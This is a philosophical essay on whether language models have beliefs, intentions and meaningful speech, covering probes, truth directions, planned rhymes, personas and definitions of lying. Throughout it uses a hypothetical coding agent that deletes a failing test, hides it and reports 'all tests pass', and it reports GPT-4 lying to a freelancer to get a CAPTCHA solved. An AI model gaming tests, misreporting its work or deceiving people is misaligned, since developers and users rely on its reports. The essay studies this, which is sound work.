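A correct list of the concepts a model represents would leave out much of what we want to know. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either. A system that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to identify propositional attitudes, which combine a proposition with an attitude such as believing, wanting or supposing. He calls this project *propositional interpretability*.

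To produce the running log he proposes, a "thought logging" system would take in the facts about a model's computations and perhaps its surroundings. His own example is a chess player's log. One for the coding agent might look like this:

- Goal: the test suite passes.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): if I delete this test, the suite will pass.
- Goal: I delete this test.
- Action: I delete this test.

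A complete log of a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs, would be impossible because the list would be endless. Anyone who believes that a test is obsolete arguably also believes that the test is obsolete or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could take the place of the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time. A network would encode these in its activations, while dormant attitudes would be stored in its weights. He also imagines a log that records which earlier attitudes led to which later ones, which would bear directly on Davidson's question of which reason an agent acted on.

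The project doesn't require models to have minds. Chalmers allows for "generalised" attitudes, which are similar to his quasi-beliefs. Even a thermostat has attitudes in his sense, since it represents the temperature and aims at a setting. He expects the work to take decades and finds that every existing method lacks something the log would need.

One difficulty is finding attitudes that nobody thought to look for, because researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition, using examples whose truth they already know. This is easy for Othello positions but hard for most other things. Causal tracing, which finds the activations most important to an answer, also handles one fact at a time. Researchers used it to edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when they gave it "Rome has a tower called", it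 didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would get both right, so it is doubtful that the edit gave the model that belief.

Researchers can use sparse auto-encoders without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse auto-encoder is a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic researchers trained one with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 100 were active at any time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise, though Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

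This still mostly gives concepts rather than propositions. Another unit was active when Claude was being sycophantic, but sycophancy is a trait and not necessarily something Claude was thinking about. Feng and colleagues have made some progress in combining concepts, using one probe for names, one for countries, and a third for which name goes with which country to read off that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers notes that nobody has shown how to extend such methods from beliefs to goals.

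Credences are also hard to measure, because a model's probabilities are for tokens rather than claims. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "The" 35%. It may be sure of the answer and unsure only whether to begin with "The capital is". Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street found no reliable alternative. If researchers ask a model how confident it is, its reply depends partly on the random choice of tokens, and if they count how often it repeats an answer, the result depends on how much randomness the user has set.

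### Is there a direction for truth?

Researchers have made the most progress with belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state must meet to count as something like a belief:

- *Accuracy*: what the model represents as true should mostly be true, at least where we would expect it to know.
- *Coherence*: its representations should be consistent with one another. If it represents a sentence as true, it should represent the sentence's negation as false.
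- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the representations should work for different subjects.
- *Use*: the representations should guide what the model does.

A probe that predicts whether sentences about geography are true could satisfy the first condition and fail the other three. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations, and it seemed to work, but they had trained it on affirmative sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes of this kind on negations of their training sentences, the probes did worse than chance. The probes were apparently detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

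Later work suggests an explanation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models have two directions related to truth. A direction here is a way in which the activations can change together. One, **g**, separates true from false in general, while the other, **p**, reverses when the sentence contains a negation. In a simplified version, the activations for true and false sentences differ by

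- **g** + **p** if the sentences are affirmative, and
- **g** − **p** if they are negated.

A probe that has seen only affirmative sentences will learn the direction **g** + **p**. On negated sentences, the difference between its scores for true and false is then

(**g** + **p**)·(**g** − **p**) = |**g**|² − |**p**|².

If **p** is longer than **g**, this is negative, and the probe will tend to call true negated sentences false. So a probe can do worse than chance on negated sentences even though the model distinguishes truth from falsehood. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can find **g** alone, and Bürger and colleagues report that **g** also works for unfamiliar topics.

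Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models represent truth and falsehood along a clear linear direction, and that this direction carries over from one set of sentences to another. By intervening inside a model, they could also make it treat a true statement as false or the reverse. These results are much better evidence of accuracy and uniformity than the early probes provided. There is still no consensus that models have beliefs, partly because it isn't clear how far they rely on these directions in ordinary use. Changing how a model labels a sentence doesn't show whether the same internal state affects what an agent does with a file.

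Friedman and Duede also doubt that the directions represent *truth*. Most true sentences in a researcher's dataset are also reasonable things to say and widely believed by experts, so a probe for either of those properties might do as well as a probe for truth. The choice of concept can matter, as it did in Othello-GPT, where classifying pieces as black or white gave very different results from classifying them by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Researchers can try to separate truth from expert opinion by using invented stories in which all the experts are wrong. But they can't train a probe on real truths that nobody knows, which are the cases where one would most like to know what a model believes.

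### Planned rhymes

Someone who intends to finish a job by Friday is committed to a way of doing it, unlike someone who only wants to finish it. Most philosophers who study this difference start from Michael Bratman's work. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) sums up his account in a phrase from Cohen and Levesque, "choice with commitment". Someone who intends to do something has to find a way to do it, rules out conflicting plans, and tracks whether the attempt is succeeding. Like the man at Anscombe's pump, they needn't intend all the side effects they expect.

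The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether anything inside language models fits this description. Friedman and Duede report his assessment of two candidates.

*Function vectors* appear when a model works out a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model will continue with "dry" without being told to give opposites. Researchers identify the attention heads (components that carry information between places in the text) that matter most to its success. They average each head's output over many examples and add the averages together. The resulting vector seems to represent the task, and its presence makes the model perform it.

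*Output features* directly affect the probabilities of particular tokens. Researchers find them by circuit tracing. They replace parts of a model with simpler components that give nearly the same outputs with far fewer active units, then trace how one unit affects another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active before it wrote the line that would end with one of them.

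| Mark of intention | What it requires | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | It has the job of making the world fit its content | Plausibly met |
| Distance in time | It can be about something well in the future | Met over at least ten tokens, perhaps further |
| Abstraction | There can be many ways of carrying it out | Met |
| Commitment | It is stable, fits with other intentions and closes the question | Doubtful |
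| Planning | It works together with other intentions as part of a plan | Only partly met |

It is hard to say that a model commits to a word, because the words it didn't choose still affect what it writes. In Friedman and Duede's version of the example, a model has settled on "hat" as its rhyme, but the line it writes would also suit "cat", and the feature for "cat" has helped shape that line. A person who has decided on "hat" is supposed to have stopped considering the alternatives. Williams concludes that if the model's states are intentions, they are so in a different sense from ours.

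Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B. Someone who intends to drive to a meeting may choose a route that passes the station, in case the traffic is bad. The alternative influences her route, but she still intends to drive. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the model is doing the same thing. The driver keeps the train in reserve because her plan might fail, whereas "cat" might just be a competing word that still has some influence. To test this, one could make "hat" impossible halfway through the line and see whether the model switches smoothly to "cat". One could also check whether the influence of "cat" grows when "hat" becomes risky.

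Ten tokens is also a very short span compared with a night's work on a software library. An agent that writes itself a plan and follows it for hours shows Bratman's marks of intention much more convincingly, but its plan is in its notes. A representationalist can count the notes as part of the system, but would still want to know whether the network relies on them.

### Grammar and dog snouts

Some philosophers who firmly believe that language models have minds think the search for internal mechanisms is misguided. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that the ordinary observation that ChatGPT answers questions is already good evidence that it has beliefs and intentions. They argue that finding a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing how a system thinks.

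Cappelen and Dever argue that a system can follow rules without consulting them as it acts. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar, but who doesn't use it when she talks. She builds her sentences from remembered phrases and rough shortcuts. When her brain is less busy, it sends some sentences to the module for checking and corrects the shortcuts that produced bad ones. Cappelen and Dever say that she is following the rules of grammar, since the rules determine which of her sentences are correct. But a researcher who recorded her brain while she was speaking would find only the shortcuts. The module could even be replaced by a linguist who corrected her from time to time, or by the habits of her community. Similarly, a model might be reasoning logically even if no probe can find the steps.

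A representationalist can accept most of this. She already explains the possibility of error by a state's history, so she can agree that facts outside the speaker determine what counts as a mistake. She can also agree that people follow rules they don't represent. If training has made an agent reluctant to delete tests, the agent may follow a rule against deletion that is not represented anywhere in its network. But a belief that a particular test is obsolete is different, because the agent acquires it at a specific moment, perhaps on reading a comment in the file. If the agent behaves differently from then on, something in it must have changed, even if only the text it is working from. So there is a change to look for, though this doesn't prove that the change is a representation with the content "this test is obsolete". The example of the grammar module gives no reason to think that a thorough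 search would miss the change.

Cappelen and Dever argue that looking inside a network isn't enough to establish what it represents. They describe researchers who study a network that recognises animals. The researchers find the image that activates one neuron most strongly, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only a pattern of pixels, which the researchers called a snout. Cappelen and Dever compare this to discovering that neurons in the shape of Argentina light up whenever you think about Aristotle, which would be bizarre but wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

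The argument is convincing against anyone who just labels a picture, but the tests for information, use and error were designed to rule out such mistakes. Researchers can show the network dogs with covered snouts, and snouts without dogs. They can also activate the neuron artificially while the network processes a picture of a cat, and see whether the network becomes more likely to output "dog". The Argentine pattern would fail such tests, because moving the person's neurons around without changing their connections would not change the person's thoughts about Aristotle.

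Cappelen and Dever could say that the tests rely on a theory of what gives a state its content, and that no probe can supply that theory. They accept that probe findings, together with further philosophical argument, might lead to conclusions about what a model thinks. Representationalists offer such an argument, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about whether we need probe findings or such an argument before saying that a model believes something.

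### Believing a thing or going along with it

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a state that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief might instead be what Bratman calls *acceptance*, which means treating something as good enough to act on. For example, a project manager may plan on the assumption that a delivery will be late without believing that it will be. Acceptances might meet the conditions because they guide what people do, have to be fairly consistent, and occur across many topics.

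For example, a developer might tell her agent to assume that all tests in a certain folder are obsolete. The agent may then represent a test as obsolete and delete it, just as it would if it had good evidence that it was. A probe trained on true and false sentences was never designed to tell such an acceptance from a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, whereas acceptances depend on what is at stake. The manager will stop assuming that the delivery will be late if the assumption becomes expensive. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to watch what models do in many circumstances, varying the prompts, the tools and how much a mistake would matter.

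The paper supports this with research on electric fish, which avoid jamming each other's electrical signals. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals across the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and realised that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey affects only a small part of the body. When they applied signals to small areas, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

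A representationalist should probably accept the advice but reject the larger conclusion. Belief and acceptance differ in their causal roles, and she has always said that a state needs the right causal role. She can find out which role the "obsolete" state plays by running the probe while she varies the evidence and the stakes. If the state disappears when the developer withdraws the instruction, or when a mistake would have serious consequences, it was an acceptance. Williams and colleagues, who defend research on mechanisms, likewise say that we can identify a part's role only by its effects on what the whole system does.

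Watching behaviour would not always be enough either. An agent that suspects a test may act as if it believed something in every situation the developers try. In that case, the state of its network might be the only thing that changes when it thinks nobody is looking. The fish example can be read this way too. The researchers learned where to look by observing how the fish hunted, but they still had to examine the brain to find the filter.

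### How good are the tools?

Researchers have become less hopeful about completely mapping a model's thoughts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the excitement of 2023, when researchers learned to match combinations of neurons with concepts in a very small model. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were producing different maps of the same model. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team turned to problems whose solutions it can test on current models. He was partly influenced by Anthropic's work on whether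 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated.

The *activation oracle*, a newer method that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, comes closer to Chalmers's log than any method he assessed. It is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. A developer could ask the oracle what the agent was trying to do when it deleted the test. Researchers have used such oracles to uncover bad behaviour that had been deliberately trained into a model, even though the oracles' own training hadn't covered such cases.

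But an answer in English is also easier to believe than a list of numbers. If the oracle replies that the agent wanted to hide a failure, it may have derived this from the activations, or it may have produced what someone would usually say about an agent that deletes tests. Its answer is therefore unverified until it passes the same checks as a probe's. The developer can alter the activations and see whether the oracle's answer changes, and whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

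### Making a description true

An internal finding can support the claim that the agent believed the test was obsolete, but it can't make the claim true. Philosophers disagree about whether the state that researchers find is part of what the belief consists in. Representationalists say it is, so for them the claim's truth depends partly on the model's internal mechanism. For interpretationists, the state is at most evidence of the belief.

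This disagreement usually makes no practical difference. If a probe finds the state, an intervention shows that the agent relies on it, and the agent treats the test as obsolete in a wide range of situations, both sides will say it believes the test is obsolete. If the state is present but the agent never uses it, both will say it lacks the belief, because representationalists also require use. They disagree when the agent behaves in every way like a believer but researchers can't find the state. With present tools, a representationalist can't conclude much from that failure, since the researchers may have looked for the wrong pattern, so she will still rely on the agent's behaviour, as everyone else does.

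She also hasn't shown that a believer *must* have such a state. The research on truth directions suggests that some models have one, but it wasn't meant to show that a system without one would have no beliefs. That claim is about what the word "belief" means, and Pautz's example of the person whose brain has no separate state for each belief counts against its strictest versions.

The case for a constitutive role is stronger when we ask *why* the agent acted. Suppose the test the agent deleted was both failing and out of date. Even an interpretationist can agree with Davidson that the agent acted on whichever belief caused the deletion. The developer can investigate which belief that was in a way that nobody could with Larry's trip to the barber's. If she has kept the full token history and the random draws, she can rerun that night, erasing only the network's representation that the test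 is out of date, and see whether the agent still issues the delete command.

If the command disappears, that representation made a difference. If the command survives but disappears when she erases the representation that the test is failing, the agent was not just tidying up. The result would be harder to interpret if the command survived either change alone and disappeared only when she made both. The agent might have acted on both reasons, or on only one, with the other able to produce the command if the first were removed. To find out which, she would have to trace how each representation affected the command in the original run, where both were present. Researchers can partly do this with circuit tracing, but the simplified components they use don't behave exactly like the model they replace.

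## When a model produces a sentence, what has been done, and by whom?

Someone asks a language model for the capital of France, and it outputs "The capital of France is Paris". Leighton uses this example in *Do LLMs Speak?* to ask whether the model has said anything. If a friend had written the same words, we would say she had told us something and meant it. The same question arises about the coding agent, because its report "all tests pass" can be a lie only if it is a statement that someone or something made.

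### What people do with words

*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains the British philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between three kinds of linguistic act. Uttering a meaningful sentence such as "Your hat is on fire" is a *locutionary* act. In uttering it, the speaker also informs or warns someone, which is an *illocutionary* act. If the warning alarms the hearer, alarming him is a *perlocutionary* act. The term "speech act" usually refers to the illocutionary kind, which includes asserting, advising, ordering and promising.

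Paul Grice gave the best-known reason for thinking that such acts need intentions. As Leighton sets out his view, a speaker means something by an utterance only if she intends

1. her audience to respond in some way, for example by forming a belief,
2. the audience to recognise that she intends this, and
3. their recognition of it to be part of why they respond.

Someone who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic may empty a theatre, but she hasn't told anybody that there is a fire.

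Some speech acts also seem to require certain abilities or states of mind. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) describes Bernard Williams's view that people can assert something sincerely only if they could have chosen to be insincere. Someone who makes a promise takes on an obligation even if she doesn't intend to keep it, but she must at least mean to be taken as committing herself. The need for a particular state of mind is most obvious with lying, because a person who repeats a false rumour in good faith isn't lying.

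### Does the sentence mean anything?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, because literal meaning depends on intentions that models lack. Most people assume, by contrast, that a sentence can have a meaning even if nobody meant anything by producing it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an example in which Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. On that interpretation, what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call it false, because she had the animal in mind. They make similar points about pronouns and words such as "tall". More generally, they argue that any string of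 marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one she is using.

The intentions they require needn't be conscious. Sita's concept of the flying animal only has to lead her to speak. But they argue that models don't have even this. The program that divides text into tokens uses how often strings of characters occur, not what they mean, and "bat" gets the same code whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can learn from sequences of amino acids, and nothing in it indicates whether its numbers stand for words or proteins.

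If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence, we would probably read it as one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning we would find there *ersatz meaning*. They think users read chatbot output the same way, by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. The pretence is often worthwhile. If someone asks which mammals can fly and the model's answer mentions a bat, reading "bat" as the animal gives the user a true belief.

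Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about "bat" applies to the code the network starts with, but not to its later activations. These combine information from the surrounding words, so they can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that activations are still open to many interpretations, but so are neurons. Their own account of implicit belief also requires only internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with the properties of those things. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to come close to meeting that requirement.

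Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the statistics of that community's texts were the same, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. From this they infer that models aren't sensitive to meaning. If this showed that a model's outputs are meaningless, it would show the same of photocopies, since a photocopier would also produce the same marks from the other community's books. But they accept that photocopies are meaningful. A photocopy gets its meaning from where its words came from, and the copier doesn't have to detect that meaning.

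Perhaps a model's words also get their meaning from their history. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Saul Kripke's work on names to argue that they do. Kripke thought that people can refer to someone they know nothing about by picking up the name from others. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with one of Kripke's examples, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. He is no longer referring to the emperor, so borrowing a name seems to require an intention to use it as others do. But the aardvark's owner has decided to break with ordinary usage, which a model with no intentions would not have done, so the example doesn't show what the model's words refer to.

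Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that ordinary linguistic conventions are enough to make a chatbot's words meaningful. Even people sometimes say something other than what they have in mind. Someone who says "turn left" when she means right has still said "left", and a driver who follows her directions will go the wrong way.

Stone and Stojnić add that we need meaning to explain what chatbots get wrong. The writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and, growing suspicious, asked if it was actually reading them. "I am actually reading them—every word", it replied, and then quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that it had not retrieved the essays. If its reply had no meaning, it couldn't have been false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the reply was false only within a pretence, but that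 is an odd explanation to give someone who relied on it to choose what to send to a literary agent.

### Borrowed meaning and new names

Lederman and Mahowald develop the idea of inherited meaning to see how much it can explain without attributing intentions to models. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. A program that picks single words at random from books also produces copies of meaningful words. But if it happened to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would call the sentence as a whole meaningless, because only chance put the words together.

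A program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which perhaps nobody has written before. The sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Language models are far more complicated, but they too reliably produce text that people can understand because they learn from such text, and they would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald think this is enough for new sentences to inherit their meaning, so "The capital of France is Paris" is meaningful whether or not the model intended anything.

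New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this from earlier texts, because nobody had called him that. They consider four groups of people whose intentions might explain the reference, and find a difficulty with each:

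- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models without this training can probably do the task as well.
- **The model's creators.** They could have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- **The user.** A random process might have generated the same prompt.
- **The reader.** If readers' understanding were enough, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain", and which croaked only on the night before a rainy day, would be speaking English.

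A model that had intentions could have intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald may have overlooked a simpler explanation. Coding agents constantly invent names for functions they have just written, and the rules of the programming language determine what those names refer to, regardless of anyone's intentions. English has looser conventions for introducing names, such as using a new name in a description that fits only one person. If a model's sentences can inherit their structure from human writing, perhaps they can inherit this convention too. Lederman and Mahowald admit that a new theory of naming might do without intentions, and such a theory seems achievable.

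### A game, a fiction or an answer?

Even if "The capital of France is Paris" is meaningful, the model may not have asserted it. Frankish tries to be as generous to models as he can, so he adopts Dennett's account of belief and desire. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married, whether Balzac was in Rome on the day of the wedding, and where an admirer should go to see the town where he married. Each answer was "Berdychiv" or consistent with it. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

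People inform and warn one another because they have needs that they can't meet alone. Frankish says that a model has no needs, so he attributes only one basic desire to it, to play what he calls the *chat game*. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative person would. On his account, a chess computer moves its queen because it wants to play chess, and ChatGPT outputs "Berdychiv" because that is a good move in the chat game. ChatGPT isn't trying to inform anyone, so it doesn't assert, advise or apologise.

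One could interpret people this way too, if all they did was talk. Frankish replies that what people say is connected to much else that they do, and that we have to attribute a wider range of desires to them to make sense of it all. This is a good reply, but it also applies to coding agents, whose reports follow hours of other activity. Suppose an agent deletes a test, removes the deletion from the change log, and leaves it out of the report. "It wanted the developer not to find out" explains all three actions, while a desire to play the chat game explains at most the last. So by Frankish's standard, an agent that does more than chat may have communicative aims.

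Mallory accepts that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, but denies that people who treat them as meaningful are deluded. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to his program ELIZA, which played a therapist called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum thought she had fallen for an illusion. But if she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play. On this view, DOCTOR was a character and the program's output was a prop, like a banana used as Brutus's dagger.

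People can learn facts from a game of make-believe. Mallory compares chatbots to pocket calculators. We "ask" a calculator for a sum and it "answers", and we rely on the result because the marks on its screen reliably match the right numbers. On this view, a user who learns the capital of France from a chatbot has imagined a character telling them, and has good reason to trust what that character says.

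This describes some conversations with chatbots well, but a developer who reads "all tests pass" isn't obviously imagining anything. She may just believe it. Sometimes another program checks for those words and releases the code without anyone reading the report. Nobody is imagining anything in that case, but customers will still receive broken software if the words are false.

Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that answering a question requires understanding it, having some belief about the answer and intending to give that answer, so ChatGPT must be able to do all three. They give this observation more weight than any theory that conflicts with it.

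The weak point is the word "answers", which we also use of devices that nobody credits with understanding, such as Mallory's calculator. If "ChatGPT answers questions" is true only in that sense, it doesn't show that ChatGPT has beliefs or intentions. A richer sense would already include what Cappelen and Dever want to prove. They could reply that ChatGPT, unlike a calculator, can explain its answer, notice that a question was ambiguous, or correct itself. That would strengthen their case considerably, but the case would then depend, like an interpretationist's, on how well beliefs and intentions explain this wider behaviour.

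Grice's conditions may also be too demanding. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit communicates well, though she probably doesn't intend her parents to recognise her intentions. If ordinary communication needs only something simpler, it is less obvious that models lack it. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) separates two simpler things that "intending" to say something might involve: producing words from an internal representation of what they mean, and planning towards a goal. The research on truth directions and planned rhymes suggests that models do a little of both. Neither is enough for Grice, who also requires an intention about the audience.

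### Promises

After Nam complained, his agent might have written "I won't delete any more tests". Leighton would say that this sentence can work as a commitment in the conversation even though the model hasn't committed itself to anything. If a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model apologises and uses the right name for the rest of the conversation, but it may repeat the mistake in a new one. It adjusts to norms, but Leighton denies that it recognises itself as bound by them. Responsibility for what it produces therefore lies with the people who build, deploy and use it.

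Storing the promise in a file that the agent reads every morning would deal with the forgetting. Leighton replies that retrieving a sentence isn't the same as owning it, because the stored text is just more input. That objection doesn't seem to hold for every possible agent. Suppose one reads its old promise, declines an easy deletion because of it, and admits to breaking the promise in another folder when it discovers that it has. It would be treating the promise much as a conscientious employee does. Leighton would still require a self-conscious grasp of the obligation, which no amount of such conduct could guarantee. But the conduct is what matters to a developer deciding whether to rely on the agent's word.

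### Is "all tests pass" a lie?

On the traditional definition, people lie if they say something they believe to be false, intending someone to believe it. The philosopher Thomas Carson thought this too narrow. Suppose a student who has cheated knows that the dean has proof but punishes only those who confess. If the student denies cheating, he doesn't expect to convince anyone, but he still seems to be lying. Some philosophers therefore drop the intention to deceive and define lying as asserting what one believes to be false. A third approach leaves out states of mind and counts false reports.

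The table applies these definitions to three agents that all report "all tests pass". The last row uses Smith and colleagues' definition of deception.

| What counts | Deleted the failing test; the rest pass | Has just read that a test failed | Never ran the tests, one of which would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false report | Depends on which tests "all" covers | Yes | Yes |
| Asserting what one believes false | Only if it believes that "all" covers the deleted test | Yes, if it believes what it read | No, unless it believes that one would fail |
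| The same, intending to deceive | Only if it also meant to mislead | Only if it also meant to mislead | No, unless it believes that one would fail and meant to mislead |
| Trying to cause a false belief | Yes, if it meant to hide the deletion | Yes, if it meant to hide the failure | Yes, if it meant her to think it had run them |

The first column describes Nam's agent, and the difficulty there is partly about what "all" means. The word always covers some group of things that the sentence doesn't specify. A host who says "everyone has arrived" isn't talking about the population of the Earth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye include words like "all" among those whose meaning depends on the speaker's intention. On their view, if the agent didn't intend any particular group of tests, its report was neither true nor false. But if the conversation determines what "all" covers, the report may have been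 false, because Nam had handed over a full set of tests and would expect a report on those. He called it "technically true" because he took it to be about the tests still in the folder.

The false-report approach is the only one a developer can apply without deciding whether her agent has beliefs. It also treats the careless agent in the third column the same as the one that has just read about the failure. That makes sense if she is counting unreliable reports, but less so if she wants to know what to fix. An agent that skips the tests needs a rule about running them, while an agent that conceals failures might follow that rule and still conceal the result.

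To apply the other definitions, she needs evidence of what the agent believed or was trying to do. Millière and Buckner discuss an unusually explicit case from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model was using a website for hiring freelancers and asked one to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The freelancer jokingly asked if he was talking to a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Then it told him it had a vision impairment. By the traditional definition this looks like a lie, since GPT-4 had just described itself as a robot and stated the purpose of the excuse.

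But a written intention may not belong to whatever wrote it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal. Claude continued by giving the goal as making paperclips and planning to keep the conversation away from the subject. Making paperclips is the standard example of a badly chosen goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal. They think the network was filling in a plausible secret for an AI character.

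### Whose threat is it?

Suppose a user asks for a story, and the model writes "Pay me by midnight or I burn the mill" in the voice of a villain. In the story, the villain has threatened the miller, but nobody has threatened the user. If we ask what the model intended, "to frighten the miller" is the wrong answer, and "to write the story the user asked for" is a much better one.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is always playing a part, even when it seems to be speaking as itself. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object and the user asks questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A person would normally have had one object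 in mind from the start. On Shanahan's account, the network keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows them down. "It was thinking of a mouse" may then be true of the character in one version of the conversation, but not of the network.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, develop a similar idea. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text about all kinds of people, and to do this it has to model what they believe and want. Suppose that in a story Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The network can continue the story with David writing her a lukewarm reference. Post-training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as we do to David, even if attributing them to the network is more doubtful.

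Their best evidence concerns what models learn from narrow training. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. When the training requests asked for insecure code, the models produced much the same code but didn't become generally malicious. This difference makes sense if the network is learning what sort of character the Assistant is, since someone who sabotages your code unasked is very different from someone who does it at your request. It would be hard to explain if training only taught a habit of writing certain code.

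Chalmers asks what we are talking to when we talk to a language model, and bases his answer on how the software runs. A single model can hold thousands of conversations at once, playing a villain in one and a nurse in another, so the model is a poor candidate for the speaker. The machine isn't much better, because different machines can handle successive replies in one conversation. He prefers something that is tied to the conversation and lasts as long as it does. Frankish assumes that the agent is a physical copy of the model, but allows that there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate agent, which is similar to Chalmers's view.

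Some of the descriptions these views give are compatible. For the story about the mill, we can say that the villain threatened the miller, that the Assistant wrote a threat because the user wanted a story, and that the network computed the probability of each token. All three are true, so it would be a mistake to argue about which was "really" going on.

Problems arise when the character's words reach a real person. Suppose the villain has access to the user's computer, writes "Pay me or I delete your files", and then deletes them. The user has lost the files even if the villain is only a character. If a novelist posts her villain's blackmail letter to a neighbour, she can't excuse herself by saying that the villain wrote it. We blame her because she knew that a real person would open it. Whether the network is like the novelist depends on whether it has any aims or knowledge apart from those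 of its characters.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about whether the network has goals of its own. At one extreme, it is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals. At the other, it is an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, which it might one day take off. In between, a simple mechanism might choose whichever character best serves some purpose, such as keeping users engaged, without any of the characters having that purpose. Or an actor with a human-like psychology might be playing the Assistant and sometimes use the role for its own ends, as an actor playing Hamlet might add a speech about actors' pay.

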